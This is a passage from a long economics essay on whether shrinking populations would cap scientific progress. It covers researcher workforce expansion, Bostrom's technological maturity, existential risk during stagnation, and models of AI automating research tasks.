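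Even if the finding is right, it is compatible with the Empty Planet result. Acemoglu and colleagues used differences in deaths during the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from the effect of having fewer people overall, and concluded that the shortage of young people drives their results. Jones's argument is about the total number of people producing ideas. A country short of workers can also buy robots invented abroad, but the world as a whole must invent its own. Low birth rates could therefore help each country that has them while slowing the growth of knowledge everywhere.

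The data also come from a period when the world's population more than tripled. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, points out that "low fertility" can mean very different rates of population decline. At 1.56 births per woman, about 40 percent of a population remains after a century, but at 0.75 only 3.5 percent does. Hayashi reported in 2025 that falling birth rates seem to help countries above replacement fertility and harm those already below it. Acemoglu and colleagues dispute that result, and few countries have been far below replacement for long enough to show who is right.

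## How much human research could still expand

The number of researchers could keep growing long after world population peaks, because so few people do research now. Jones estimated that there were fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. By 2023 there were 1,486 researchers per million people, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026), which makes about 12 million. Several times as many people could probably do research, which would delay a ceiling on knowledge by a century or more but wouldn't remove it if the population kept shrinking.

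### Growth in the number of researchers

In 2021 Jones saw signs that the growth of the research workforce was slowing. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Research employment growth across the OECD slowed by about a third. In a semi-endogenous model, a permanent slowdown of that size would eventually slow income growth by a third too. China made up for most of the slowdown. With China and Russia included, research employment growth fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent a year.

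More recent figures look better. The UN Statistics Division finds that the number of researchers worldwide grew by 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023. In the United States it rose by 38 percent between 2013 and 2022, according to Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026), or 3.7 percent a year, which is faster than before 2003. The European Union's total rose by almost half in the decade to 2024. China's more than doubled in ten years, to 3.01 million, a quarter of the world's researchers, while Japan's rose by only 6 percent. Most of the increase is probably real, because world research spending also grew by 4.9 percent a year after inflation, but some may come from better surveys or from firms classing more staff as researchers.

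It is harder to say how much China's researchers add to the world's stock of ideas. Jones does not know how much of their work is catching up with technology that exists elsewhere, but some of it clearly isn't. Jones notes in a later paper that Tsinghua University produced more of the most-cited 10% of papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2013 and 2016 than any other university. Spending is also hard to compare. OECD (2026) estimates suggest that China spent about as much on research as the United States in 2024 after adjusting for local prices, but only half as much at market exchange rates. The price-adjusted comparison is the better guide to research effort, because Chinese laboratories pay local wages.

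If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.4 percent a year, it would triple in about 25 years and be 33 times as large in about 80. With a constant population, one person in twenty would then be a researcher. The present pace therefore cannot last much beyond this century.

### Talent in poorer countries

Most of the people who could become researchers live where research jobs are scarce.

| Region | Researchers per million people, 2023 | Research spending as a percentage of GDP, 2023 |
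| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,864 | 1.80 |
| Europe and Northern America | 4,358 | 2.55 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 2,100 | 2.42 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1,200 | 1.08 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 | 0.57 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 353 | 0.55 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 88 | 0.38 |

If the whole world had as many researchers per person as Europe and Northern America, there would be 2.9 times as many as now. Jones thinks the number could grow by a factor of 3 or even 7 as poorer countries develop. Seven times Jones's 10 million would be 70 million, or about 8,700 per million people. The whole world would then have about as many researchers per person as Denmark, which had 8,500 per million in 2023, according to Statistics Denmark's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants*.

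Central and Southern Asia, which includes India, could supply about 8 million more researchers if it had as many per person as Europe. Its researchers per person rose by half between 2015 and 2023, and at that pace it would catch up in about fifty years. But its research spending fell slightly as a share of GDP over the same period, so the pace may not hold. Sub-Saharan Africa has barely started to catch up, and it has the world's highest birth rates, so a growing share of the world's children will be born where they have the least chance of becoming scientists.

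Migration could bring some of this talent into research sooner. Arkolakis, Lee and Peters, and separately Prato, studied Europe and the United States and found that looser immigration rules can move inventors to places where they are more productive. Development takes longer, and the schooling that turns more people into researchers also tends to lower birth rates, making later generations smaller.

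### Talent that rich countries miss

Women made up 3 percent of inventors on American patents in 1976 and only 14 percent in 2023. Women's share of younger American lawyers rose from 3 percent in 1960 to 49 percent in 2023. *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth* (Brouillette 2025) estimates how much economic growth is lost because so few inventors are women, assuming that men and women have equal talent for research.

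Brouillette considers three barriers to women becoming inventors. Women may earn less than men for the same research, motherhood may cut into their working hours, and girls may never come across inventing as a possible career. Female inventors are only slightly more productive than male ones. If low pay were the main barrier, the difference would be much larger, because only exceptionally able women would accept the pay. Mothers in research work about 5 percent fewer hours than women without children, which is too small a gap to explain why so few women do research. Brouillette attributes the rest of the shortage to a lack of exposure to inventing.

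In the model, removing all three barriers raises American research effort by 49 percent within fifty years and income per person by 14.2 percent in the long run. Half of the income gain takes 76 years to arrive, so growth over the next century is only about 0.09 percentage points a year faster. That is well below the 0.3 points that Jones cites from a 2021 version of the study. The number of inventors hardly changes, because talented women replace less talented men. If unequal pay explained the whole gap, removing it would raise incomes by only 3.6 percent, because low pay mostly deters women who were close to choosing another job, whereas a lack of exposure keeps out brilliant women as often as mediocre ones.

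Brouillette does not measure exposure directly, but treats it as whatever the other two barriers leave unexplained. That would include any difference in the careers that women and men prefer. The model also predicts that women make up 17 percent of people in science and engineering programmes, but the actual figure is 35 percent. It probably overstates how many women are never exposed to research.

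Exposure to inventors also seems to affect who becomes one. Bell, Chetty and colleagues found in 2019 that girls who grow up around women with patents in a field are more likely to patent in that field themselves. Children from poor neighbourhoods and some racial groups have less contact with inventors than other children with equally good maths scores. According to a 2025 IMF article, giving the most able 1 percent of people equal opportunities regardless of family background could raise GDP growth rates by 55 percent.

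That figure looks far larger than Brouillette's, but much of the difference may come from the growth model. If growth is proportional to research effort, as in Romer's model, growing 55 percent faster takes 55 percent more effective research. In a semi-endogenous model with γ at a third, the same increase in research eventually raises incomes by 16 percent and then has no further effect on growth. Brookings' *Policies to broaden participation in the innovation process* cites even lower estimates, with gains of 0.6 to 4.4 percent in GDP per person from including more women and minorities.

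### A larger share of workers in research

Countries could also put more of their workers into research. In the average OECD country, 11 of every 1,000 workers are researchers. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN, 2026) sets a long-term goal of 15, based on the average of the best-performing countries. Reaching that goal would raise the OECD average by about a third.

The share of people who do research could in principle go much higher. If it were 5 percent, the world would have 33 times as many researchers as now, and they would make up more than a tenth of all workers. For comparison, all scientists, engineers and computing professionals, most of whom do no research, make up about 7 percent of workers in OECD and EU countries and less than 2 percent in India, according to the OECD.

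New recruits would probably be less able on average than existing researchers. Brouillette assumes that research talent follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.26, based on how unequal inventors' earnings are. If the most able people become researchers first, doubling the share of a population in research then adds only about 15 percent to effective research. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers in the United States halved as the share of workers in research rose 2.3-fold, which implies almost the same figure. Both estimates use pay as a measure of ability, but pay may be a poor guide to what someone discovers.

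A country that has done little research can recruit its most talented people first, so it should add to the world's research roughly in proportion to its population. Suppose the world reached Europe's density of researchers, then kept recruiting until 5 percent of people did research. The first step would multiply effective research by 2.9. The second would multiply it by only about 1.6, even though it would add far more people. After both steps, the world would have 33 times as many researchers and about five times as much effective research.

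### Longer careers, funding and institutions

If researchers worked for fifty years instead of forty, there would be about a quarter more of them at any time, with no extra years of training. With γ at a third, that would raise incomes by about 8 percent in the long run. The gain would be smaller if older researchers are less productive or keep younger ones out of senior posts.

Subsidizing research has a modest effect in Brouillette's model. A 30 percent subsidy raises consumption per person by only 1.5 percent in the long run, about a tenth of the gain from removing the barriers to women, because it mostly attracts people who were not quite good enough to choose research without it. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) found that when talented students cannot afford the training, education subsidies may raise productivity more than tax credits for research.

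Government research budgets across the OECD fell by 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024, according to the OECD. In the nine countries with figures for 2025, they fell by more than 5 percent, including 7.9 percent in the United States. Total research spending still grew by 2.6 percent in 2024, and business accounts for 73 percent of it. But firms have little reason to pay for discoveries they cannot sell, so basic science is the most exposed to these cuts.

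Better institutions could help the same researchers achieve more. Funders make poor decisions, researchers duplicate each other's work, and large employers may keep inventors in jobs where they achieve less than they could elsewhere. Lehr argued in a 2023 paper that firms' power over the inventors they employ can lead to substantial misallocation of research. Economists do not know how much these problems reduce research output. If reforms doubled what each researcher achieves, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of researchers with no duplicated work, but it would be a one-time gain, like the gain from moving workers to better firms.

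### What expansion would buy

Some of these sources can be combined. If every country had as many researchers per person as Europe, research effort would grow by a factor of 2.9. Removing the barriers to women would multiply that by perhaps 1.5, and longer careers by 1.25, for a total of about 5.4. Helping able children from poor families become researchers might raise the total to about 8. These estimates overlap, and two of them are based on the United States alone, but they suggest that Jones's sevenfold increase is possible, if optimistic.

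The table shows the effects such increases would have. The second column compares incomes with what they would otherwise have been, assuming a growing population and a γ of a third. The last two columns are based on research effort rising at once and then shrinking by 1 percent a year. They also assume that β is 3, λ is 1 and ideas are now growing by 1 percent a year.

| Research effort (today = 1) | Long-run income | Ceiling on the stock of ideas (today = 1) | Years until effort is back to today's level |
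| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.2 | 110 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 2.8 | 190 |
| 33 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 350 |

Jones calculates that a three- to sevenfold increase in the number of researchers would raise growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year if half of the resulting income gain came within a century. That could more than double the long-run growth rate of 0.3 percent that Jones expects. If γ were 0.9, as one of the migration studies found, tripling the number of researchers would make people 2.7 times as rich instead of 1.44 times.

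The ceilings depend even more on β. Seven times the research effort would lift the ceiling to 8 times today's level with β at 1, but only 2.8 times with β at 3. β also affects how much the falling ability of new recruits matters. If 33 times as many researchers do only five times as much research, the ceiling with β at 3 is 2.5 times today's level rather than 4.6. But with Ekerdt and Wu's β of about 1, which already allows for falling ability, a fivefold increase in researchers lifts the ceiling to six times today's level.

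None of these measures removes the ceiling, because effective research would still shrink even if there were seven times as much of it. To remove the ceiling, people would have to stop that decline, which they could do by having enough children to replace themselves, ending death from ageing, or making each researcher more productive every year for ever.

Delay could still be valuable, because an extra 190 years would give birth rates a long time to recover. If the population stopped shrinking, a larger share of people in research would make up for its smaller size. In the earlier example, population settles at 1.25 billion, an eighth of its starting level. With eight times today's share of people in research, it would have as many researchers as the starting population. That share would be about 40 percent higher than Denmark's.

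### Whether better researchers could replace more researchers

If each generation of researchers were sufficiently better than the last, a shrinking number of them could sustain progress. Lucas's model of learning allows this, and Jones puts its key assumption into a more general equation:

yearly change in skill = u × h^ψ − δ × h

Here h is a person's skill, u is the share of time spent learning, δ is the rate at which skill fades, and ψ (psi) measures how much existing skill helps with learning more. Lucas assumed that ψ is 1, so steady study can make skill grow by a constant percentage for ever. If ψ is below 1, skill eventually levels off. With ψ at 0.5, for example, people who double their study time eventually become four times as skilled.

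History does not support a ψ of 1. If ψ were 1, countries that spend more time on education would grow permanently faster, so the United States, with its high level of schooling, should have outgrown other countries throughout the twentieth century. Growth should also have sped up as schooling increased. Neither happened. But if ψ were only slightly below 1, skill could still improve for a long time before levelling off, so Jones's objection is stronger against endless growth than against a few more centuries of it.

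Other economists have argued that better education partly makes up for smaller families. In a 2013 model by Holger Strulik, Klaus Prettner and Alexia Prskawetz, parents who have fewer children educate each one better, so growth over the next few generations can be considerably faster than one would expect from the number of people alone.

With 1.5 births per woman, however, each generation would have to be 40 percent more productive than the last to do the same amount of research. If a year of schooling adds 5 to 7 percent, each generation would need five to seven more years of it than the last, about twice what Americans gained per generation in the twentieth century. After three generations, students would need 15 to 21 extra years of education, which would use up much of their careers. Education could therefore offset population decline for one generation, or perhaps two, but not indefinitely.

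Cognitive enhancement would avoid this problem if it made people more capable without longer training. A drug that made every researcher 50 percent more productive would have the same effect as 50 percent more researchers, raising the ceiling from 1.6 to 1.8 times today's level. Genetic selection might also raise research productivity in each generation. To offset a fertility rate of 1.5, the gain would have to be 40 percent every thirty years, and nobody knows whether that is biologically possible for long.

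Narrow software also multiplies what people can do, but the work it leaves to them limits the gain. If programs took over half of a researcher's tasks and required none of the researcher's time, the researcher could do at most twice as much work. If they took over nine-tenths, the limit would be ten times as much. To offset a population decline of 1 percent a year, software would have to take over 1 percent of the remaining human work every year. After 230 years, people would be doing a tenth of what they do now, and it would be hard to still call the software an instrument.

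## Whether progress would stop short of what technology can achieve

In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom defined technological maturity as having the capabilities for close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. A mature civilisation could presumably cure nearly every disease and live around other stars. If humanity survives but never reaches maturity, Bostrom calls this permanent stagnation. He counts it as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because people would never achieve most of what they could have. Civilisation could collapse without recovering, go through endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or get stuck on a plateau, which is what a shrinking number of researchers would lead to.

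### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, earlier gave a reason to expect that civilisation would reach maturity. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions would then affect only when each capability arrives. For example, if funders neglected fusion power for two centuries, better magnets and materials developed for other purposes might make it easy enough for a small team to achieve.

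The conjecture could be false, because some physically possible technologies might be too difficult to develop however long people tried. Bostrom doubts that this would keep civilisation near its present level. A technology that requires many steps can still be developed, given enough time, if each step is feasible. A real barrier would have to be something like a machine so complex and intolerant of errors that engineers could not build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Such barriers would also have to block every route to a radically different human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, although a world that never builds AI researchers has already closed the AI route.

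Population decline also threatens the conjecture, by making research effectively cease. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, about 500 people will still be doing research a thousand years from now. But all the research from today onward will add up to only 100 years of work at today's level. Researchers would never complete a technology that needs another 1,000 such years, even if every step were feasible.

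Bostrom also considered whether humanity might choose to stop developing technology. He thought it unlikely, because every country and underground movement would have to give up research for tens of thousands of years. Low fertility doesn't require such an agreement, because couples decide separately how many children to have, but it would also have to be worldwide and last indefinitely to cause permanent stagnation.

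### The argument for permanent stagnation

The argument that human-only science would never reach maturity has five premises:

1. Research keeps getting harder.
2. Research effort cannot keep growing.
3. The population shrinks for ever.
4. The resulting ceiling on knowledge is below technological maturity.
5. Nothing later reverses the decline.

The argument would still work if research were not getting harder, because technology reaches a ceiling if the population keeps shrinking, even in Romer's model. The difficulty of research only affects how high that ceiling is.

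Research has probably been getting harder for a long time. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimate that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold since 1800. Productivity in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady rate since then, so the estimate depends on how much research effort has grown. In one calculation, effort grows by 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 4 percent in the twentieth, for a total rise of about 1,000-fold. Another multiplies a 15-fold rise in the number of people who could contribute to research by a 30-fold rise in the share who do, for a total rise of 450-fold. These figures are rough, because many inventors in 1800 were craftsmen whom nobody counted as researchers.

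### Older predictions that science would end

People have predicted the end of scientific progress before. In 1969, Gunther Stent argued that molecular biology, his own field, had solved most of its central problems and that scientific progress as a whole would soon wind down. A few years later, biologists learned to cut and recombine DNA, which opened up genetic engineering and gave the field a new set of questions.

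In 1996 the science journalist John Horgan argued that scientists would make no more discoveries as profound as evolution, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA. His prediction has held up better. Physicists still have no confirmed theory that unites quantum mechanics with general relativity, although in 1998 astronomers found, to almost everyone's surprise, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

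Even if Horgan is right about fundamental discoveries, technology could advance a long way. Gene editing did not depend on new laws of physics. Bostrom argues that the known laws already seem to allow technologies that would transform the human condition. Engineers can sometimes show that a machine is physically possible long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this method theoretical applied science.

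In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that science never runs out of discoveries, but that the number of first-rate ones grows only with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of all the research ever done yields about the same number of them. If effort grows exponentially, first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate. This fits the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers has held steady while the number of scientists multiplied, although disruptiveness is judged from citations, which are a poor measure of discovery.

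If each first-rate discovery also raised productivity by the same percentage, Rescher's law would match the semi-endogenous model. If research to date amounts to about 33 effort-years, as estimated earlier, a constant workforce would take 33 years to double that total, another 67 to double it again, and another 133 for the third doubling. Ten doublings would take about 34,000 years in total. Under Rescher's law, progress therefore slows, and it ends only if the total amount of research is finite.

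### How much research it would take

Nobody knows how far today's technology is from maturity, but the growth models show how long a given improvement would take. The table assumes that research effort stays constant, λ is 1 and the stock of ideas now grows by 1 percent a year.

| Rise in the stock of ideas | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 290 years | 900 years | 5,000 years | 33,000 years |
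| 100-fold | 760 years | 9,900 years | 500,000 years | 33 million years |
| 1,000-fold | 1,500 years | 100,000 years | 50 million years | 33 billion years |

For comparison, Bostrom notes that world income per person rose almost tenfold in the twentieth century, though part of that came from more capital and education.

Earth will not stay habitable long enough for the slowest of these cases. The Sun is gradually brightening, which will eventually starve plants of carbon dioxide or evaporate the oceans. What We Owe The Future cites estimates that people could survive on Earth for another 1.3 billion years, but uses a more cautious figure of 500 million. In that time, a constant workforce would raise the stock of ideas about 250-fold if β is 3, or more than 3,000-fold if β is 2, the value MacAskill's notes derive by measuring progress with GDP per person instead of TFP.

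If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, these times are shorter. With λ at a half and β at 1.5, values that fit the American data equally well, a tenfold rise takes about 2,000 years instead of 33,000.

Research effort could also grow well beyond today's level if the population recovered. If all land outside Antarctica were as densely populated as the Netherlands, Earth would hold about 70 billion people. If the share of researchers also matched Denmark's, there would be 50 times as many researchers as now. With β at 3, a tenfold rise would then take about 670 years, ignoring duplicated work and the lower ability of new recruits, but a thousandfold rise would still take 670 million years.

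Settling other stars would supply far more researchers. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a civilisation spread across it could manage even 33 billion effort-years. But even at the speed of light, ideas would take at least 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant groups would repeat a lot of each other's work. People would also have to develop interstellar travel first, and they might not have enough researchers to do so.

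A shrinking population would do far less research. With 1.8 births per woman, the population eventually falls by about 0.5 percent a year, which leaves 200 effort-years, too few for a tenfold rise even with β at 0.2. If the world first had seven times as many researchers, it would have 1,400 effort-years left, enough for a tenfold rise with β at 0.2 or 1 but not at 2 or 3. With a constant share of people in research, the population could shrink by no more than 0.003 percent a year for a tenfold rise to be possible with β at 3.

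A population that keeps shrinking at a realistic rate would probably fall short of technological maturity if reaching it requires ten times today's stock of ideas. The outcome is much less clear if it requires only twice today's stock.

### Why averages may mislead

TFP is a poor measure of how close people are to any particular capability. It averages progress across the economy, giving the most weight to whatever people spend most on. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while American TFP less than doubled.

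Fields also differ in how much progress a given amount of further research would bring. Suppose that chip research and crop research each have the equivalent of 100 years of work left at the field's current level of effort. With a β of 0.2 and growth of 35 percent a year, as in the historical data, chip density would rise another 33,000-fold. With a β of 5, in the middle of the range for crops, and growth of 1.3 percent a year, crop yields would rise only about 1.5-fold.

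Transistors packed 33,000 times more densely on a flat chip would be about an atom's width apart, so chip makers would probably reach the limits of physics before they ran out of research. A civilisation could come close to maturity in computing while its farms improved little. The ceiling on average productivity therefore does not determine which capabilities people would have when productivity reached it.

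A few technologies might also change how much research people could do. A person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, according to Bostrom. If medicine achieved this for everyone, the population would shrink by only about 0.1 percent a year even if nobody had any more children. That would allow ten times as much future research as a 1 percent annual decline. With β at 3, it would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's level. This assumes that people could stay productive as researchers for centuries, which may be harder than keeping them alive.

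TFP would reflect little of such a medical advance, because measured output does not include longer life. Yet the advance would help later research more than a large rise in the productivity of shops or factories. MacAskill also considers cloning people with exceptional research ability. His notes quote a scientist who helped to clone monkeys and who said in 2018 that no technical barrier prevents human cloning. Cloning might produce better researchers, but it would not by itself produce more people, because someone would still have to raise the children.

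These possibilities make the ceiling a less reliable guide to the long-run future. They do not make technological maturity likely, because the discoveries they require could themselves lie beyond the ceiling. For example, nobody has a good estimate of how many effort-years a cure for ageing would take.

### How long a decline could last

A population cannot shrink by a constant percentage forever. At 1 percent a year, ten billion people would shrink to one person in about 2,300 years. Long before then, the population would have to stop shrinking or die out.

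If a shrinking population died out, the result would be extinction, not permanent stagnation as Bostrom defines it. If it stopped shrinking, the ceiling on knowledge would disappear. Low fertility would therefore cause permanent stagnation only if something else were also true, most plausibly that the smaller population forgot ideas as fast as it found new ones.

A small population that kept its knowledge might still take a very long time to advance. With an eighth of today's researchers and β at 3, a tenfold rise would take about 270,000 years. But its birth rates would probably change during that time. Bostrom points out that if a pattern has some chance of ending in each period, it will eventually end unless that chance shrinks toward zero fast enough. He was discussing cycles of collapse and recovery, but the same reasoning applies to low fertility.

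For example, if growth had a 5 percent chance of restarting in each century, the chance that it had not restarted would be 60 percent after a thousand years and 0.6 percent after ten thousand. If humanity also had a 1 percent chance of dying out each century, growth would restart before extinction about five times out of six. The 5 percent figure is invented, and the true chance might fall as the population shrank, but even a small chance of recovery makes a very long stagnation unlikely if it stays constant.

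MacAskill makes a similar argument about culture. Over thousands of years many different societies might arise, and only one would need to value research and have enough children for progress to continue. Such a society might grow out of a high-fertility group, if the group can keep its members. A ban on AI doing research would also have to survive all these cultural changes for science to remain human-only.

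There are reasons to expect a longer delay. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400, but science later advanced elsewhere. MacAskill worries that if a single global culture lost interest in science or in having children, there would be no outsiders to take over. The notes to What We Owe The Future add that a country might have to rebuild its population for hundreds of years before new technology made it richer. People would therefore need some reason other than prosperity to start rebuilding.

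MacAskill illustrates how much a small chance of a very long stagnation raises the average length. If stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, its average length is 1,180 years.

In his notes, MacAskill gives a 35 percent chance that growth slows toward stagnation this century, 30 percent that it speeds up (perhaps because of AI), 25 percent that it continues at about today's rate, and 10 percent that a catastrophe kills billions. Ruling out faster growth and keeping the other chances in proportion raises the chance of stagnation to 50 percent. The online essay *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* overstates this estimate when it describes MacAskill's argument as resting on the idea that stagnation is inevitable. His estimate also concerns slow growth this century, not a permanent end to progress.

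A collapse could also cause permanent stagnation. MacAskill estimates a roughly 1 percent chance that a catastrophe this century sends humanity back to preindustrial technology. He puts the chance of recovery at 95 percent or more, but below 90 percent if people had already burned the fossil fuels that are easiest to reach.

### The danger of waiting

A long stagnation could end in a disaster that people would otherwise have escaped. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of existential catastrophe. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays above zero forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium.

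Going back to an earlier level of technology would not solve the problem. The economists imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If they repeated that century enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

Faster progress can reduce the total risk in this model, even if it temporarily raises the risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose civilisation must pass through a period with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If the period lasts a thousand years, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent, but if it lasts two hundred, the chance is 18 percent. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that growth leads to safety and stagnation is the risky choice.

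This reasoning assumes that more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people often assert this without defending it strongly. In response, Trammell and Aschenbrenner added policy to their model. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may then rise before falling toward zero.

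Wealth may not make countries that cautious. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X risk and growth* argues that stopping progress now might be better if the risk is low today but will become very high before it falls. Stopping would postpone disaster, but in the basic model it could not prevent one forever.

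Stagnation is safer if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than living with old ones. If each major invention carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, a civilisation that stops inventing avoids the remaining risks, while one that invents faster only faces them sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can increase the total risk in this case. Both kinds of danger probably exist. A new laboratory experiment might accidentally create a deadly pathogen, and once the method is known, terrorists could use it in any later year.

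Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. But people may be unable to choose that rate. Aschenbrenner warned in the original draft that if the returns to research diminish rapidly and a larger economy creates much more risk, a catastrophe may be unavoidable. Falling research productivity would make that combination more likely.

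MacAskill estimates that civilisation has a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of ending this century, not counting a takeover by AI. If the risk per century stayed in that range, the chance of civilisation ending would be about 1 to 9 percent over the 900 years that a constant workforce needs for a tenfold rise with β at 1, and 28 to 96 percent over the 33,000 years it needs with β at 3. Some estimates are higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in thirty this century, which would come to 26 percent over 900 years if it did not change.

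What We Owe The Future adds the risk during stagnation to the risks of new technology, because people would still face the latter when progress resumed. Little of the risk during stagnation would come from nature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, or less than 4 percent over 33,000 years. Most of the danger would come from weapons and pathogens that people already know how to make, or soon will.

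## What AI researchers would change

Research effort has so far depended on the number of people, which is why progress slows or levels off when populations shrink or stop growing. If machines did the research, effort could grow as fast as people built computers, regardless of the birth rate.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes AI researchers as restoring the old feedback loop between population and technology, which broke around 1880 as people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI systems could replace the missing people, because a richer economy can always build more of them. Growth sped up while the old loop lasted, so Davidson considers it plausible, though far from certain, that the world economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100.

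Growing research effort would greatly shorten the longest waits. With β at 3, a tenfold rise in the stock of ideas takes 33,000 effort-years and a thousandfold rise takes 33 billion. If effort grew by 10 percent a year, the tenfold rise would take about 85 years and the thousandfold rise about 230. After 230 years, the world would be doing more than 3 billion times as much research a year as it does now, so energy or materials might run short before then.

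### Automating research task by task

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Every task is essential, so doing one extremely well cannot make up for neglecting another.

Suppose a laboratory has 80 researchers and eight tasks, with ten people on each. If machines take over four tasks, the laboratory can put 20 people on each of the other four. If it needs the tasks in fixed proportions, its output doubles. Output doubles again when only two tasks are left for people, and again when only one is left.

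A single round of automation raises the amount of research but does not change its long-run growth rate, as long as β is above zero. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, however, effective research can grow exponentially with a constant number of people. With λ at 1, the result is:

growth rate of A = (growth of effective research from automation + growth rate of researchers) / β

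For example, suppose machines take over 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, and β is 3. The stock of ideas then grows by about 1 percent a year, with no ceiling, even though the population is shrinking. To offset a 1 percent annual decline in researchers, machines need to take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year if the tasks come in fixed proportions, or slightly less if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another.

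The formula works only if laboratories always have plenty of machines. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant population, this requires β to be below 1. If β is higher, each advance raises the need for research more than it raises the economy's ability to build machines for it.

### Harder problems for machines too

Aghion, Jones and Jones also work out a case in which tasks substitute for each other more easily. A constant number of researchers can then sustain exponential growth if this ratio equals 1:

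(σ × share of research done by machines) / (β × share of other work done by people)

As before, σ is how strongly income responds to ideas. Growth accelerates without limit if the ratio is above 1, and fades if it is below 1 unless the population grows. The table gives the shares that bring the ratio to 1 when σ is 1.

| β | Share of research machines must do, if they do a third of other work | Share of other work machines must do, if they do all research |
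| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 13% | None |
| 1 | 67% | None |
| 2 | Not enough even at 100% | 50% |
| 3 | Not enough even at 100% | 67% |

If β is 3, each 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas takes 3 percent more research than the last. But if machines do a third of the work outside research, each rise lets the economy build only about 1.5 percent more machines. Fully automated laboratories would therefore still slow down unless machines also did most of that other work. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because computers have improved much faster than most other equipment, so a fixed budget buys more machine research every year.

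β might also be lower for machines than for people. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that the burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human minds, and an AI might absorb far more of what is already known. Machines would not have to recruit less able colleagues either, since they could copy the best one. Together, those two causes might account for up to a factor of 6 in the 41-fold fall in American research productivity. Without them, β would be about 1.7 instead of 3.4. But if researchers are running out of easy discoveries, machines will run out too. As the three economists write, AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

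Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. Jones makes a similar point about research, which has been gaining better tools for a century. Growth might have slowed without those tools, but past automation clearly did not make it explosive. Jones adds that there may be a best possible idea. If so, fully automated research would reach that limit, technological maturity, in a finite time, and later growth would come from building more machines.

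### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that holds back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely good at all the thinking work that could be done remotely. They take that work to be a third of the economy. The gain is small because people would still do everything else at their old speed. This estimate assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If they were much better substitutes, output would more than triple.

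Research also has weak links, steps that limit overall progress even when AI speeds up the others. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, even if AI designs it quickly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over research and production, with β at 3. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite by about 2060. But if people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth in both cases eventually falls to 0.5 percent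 a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

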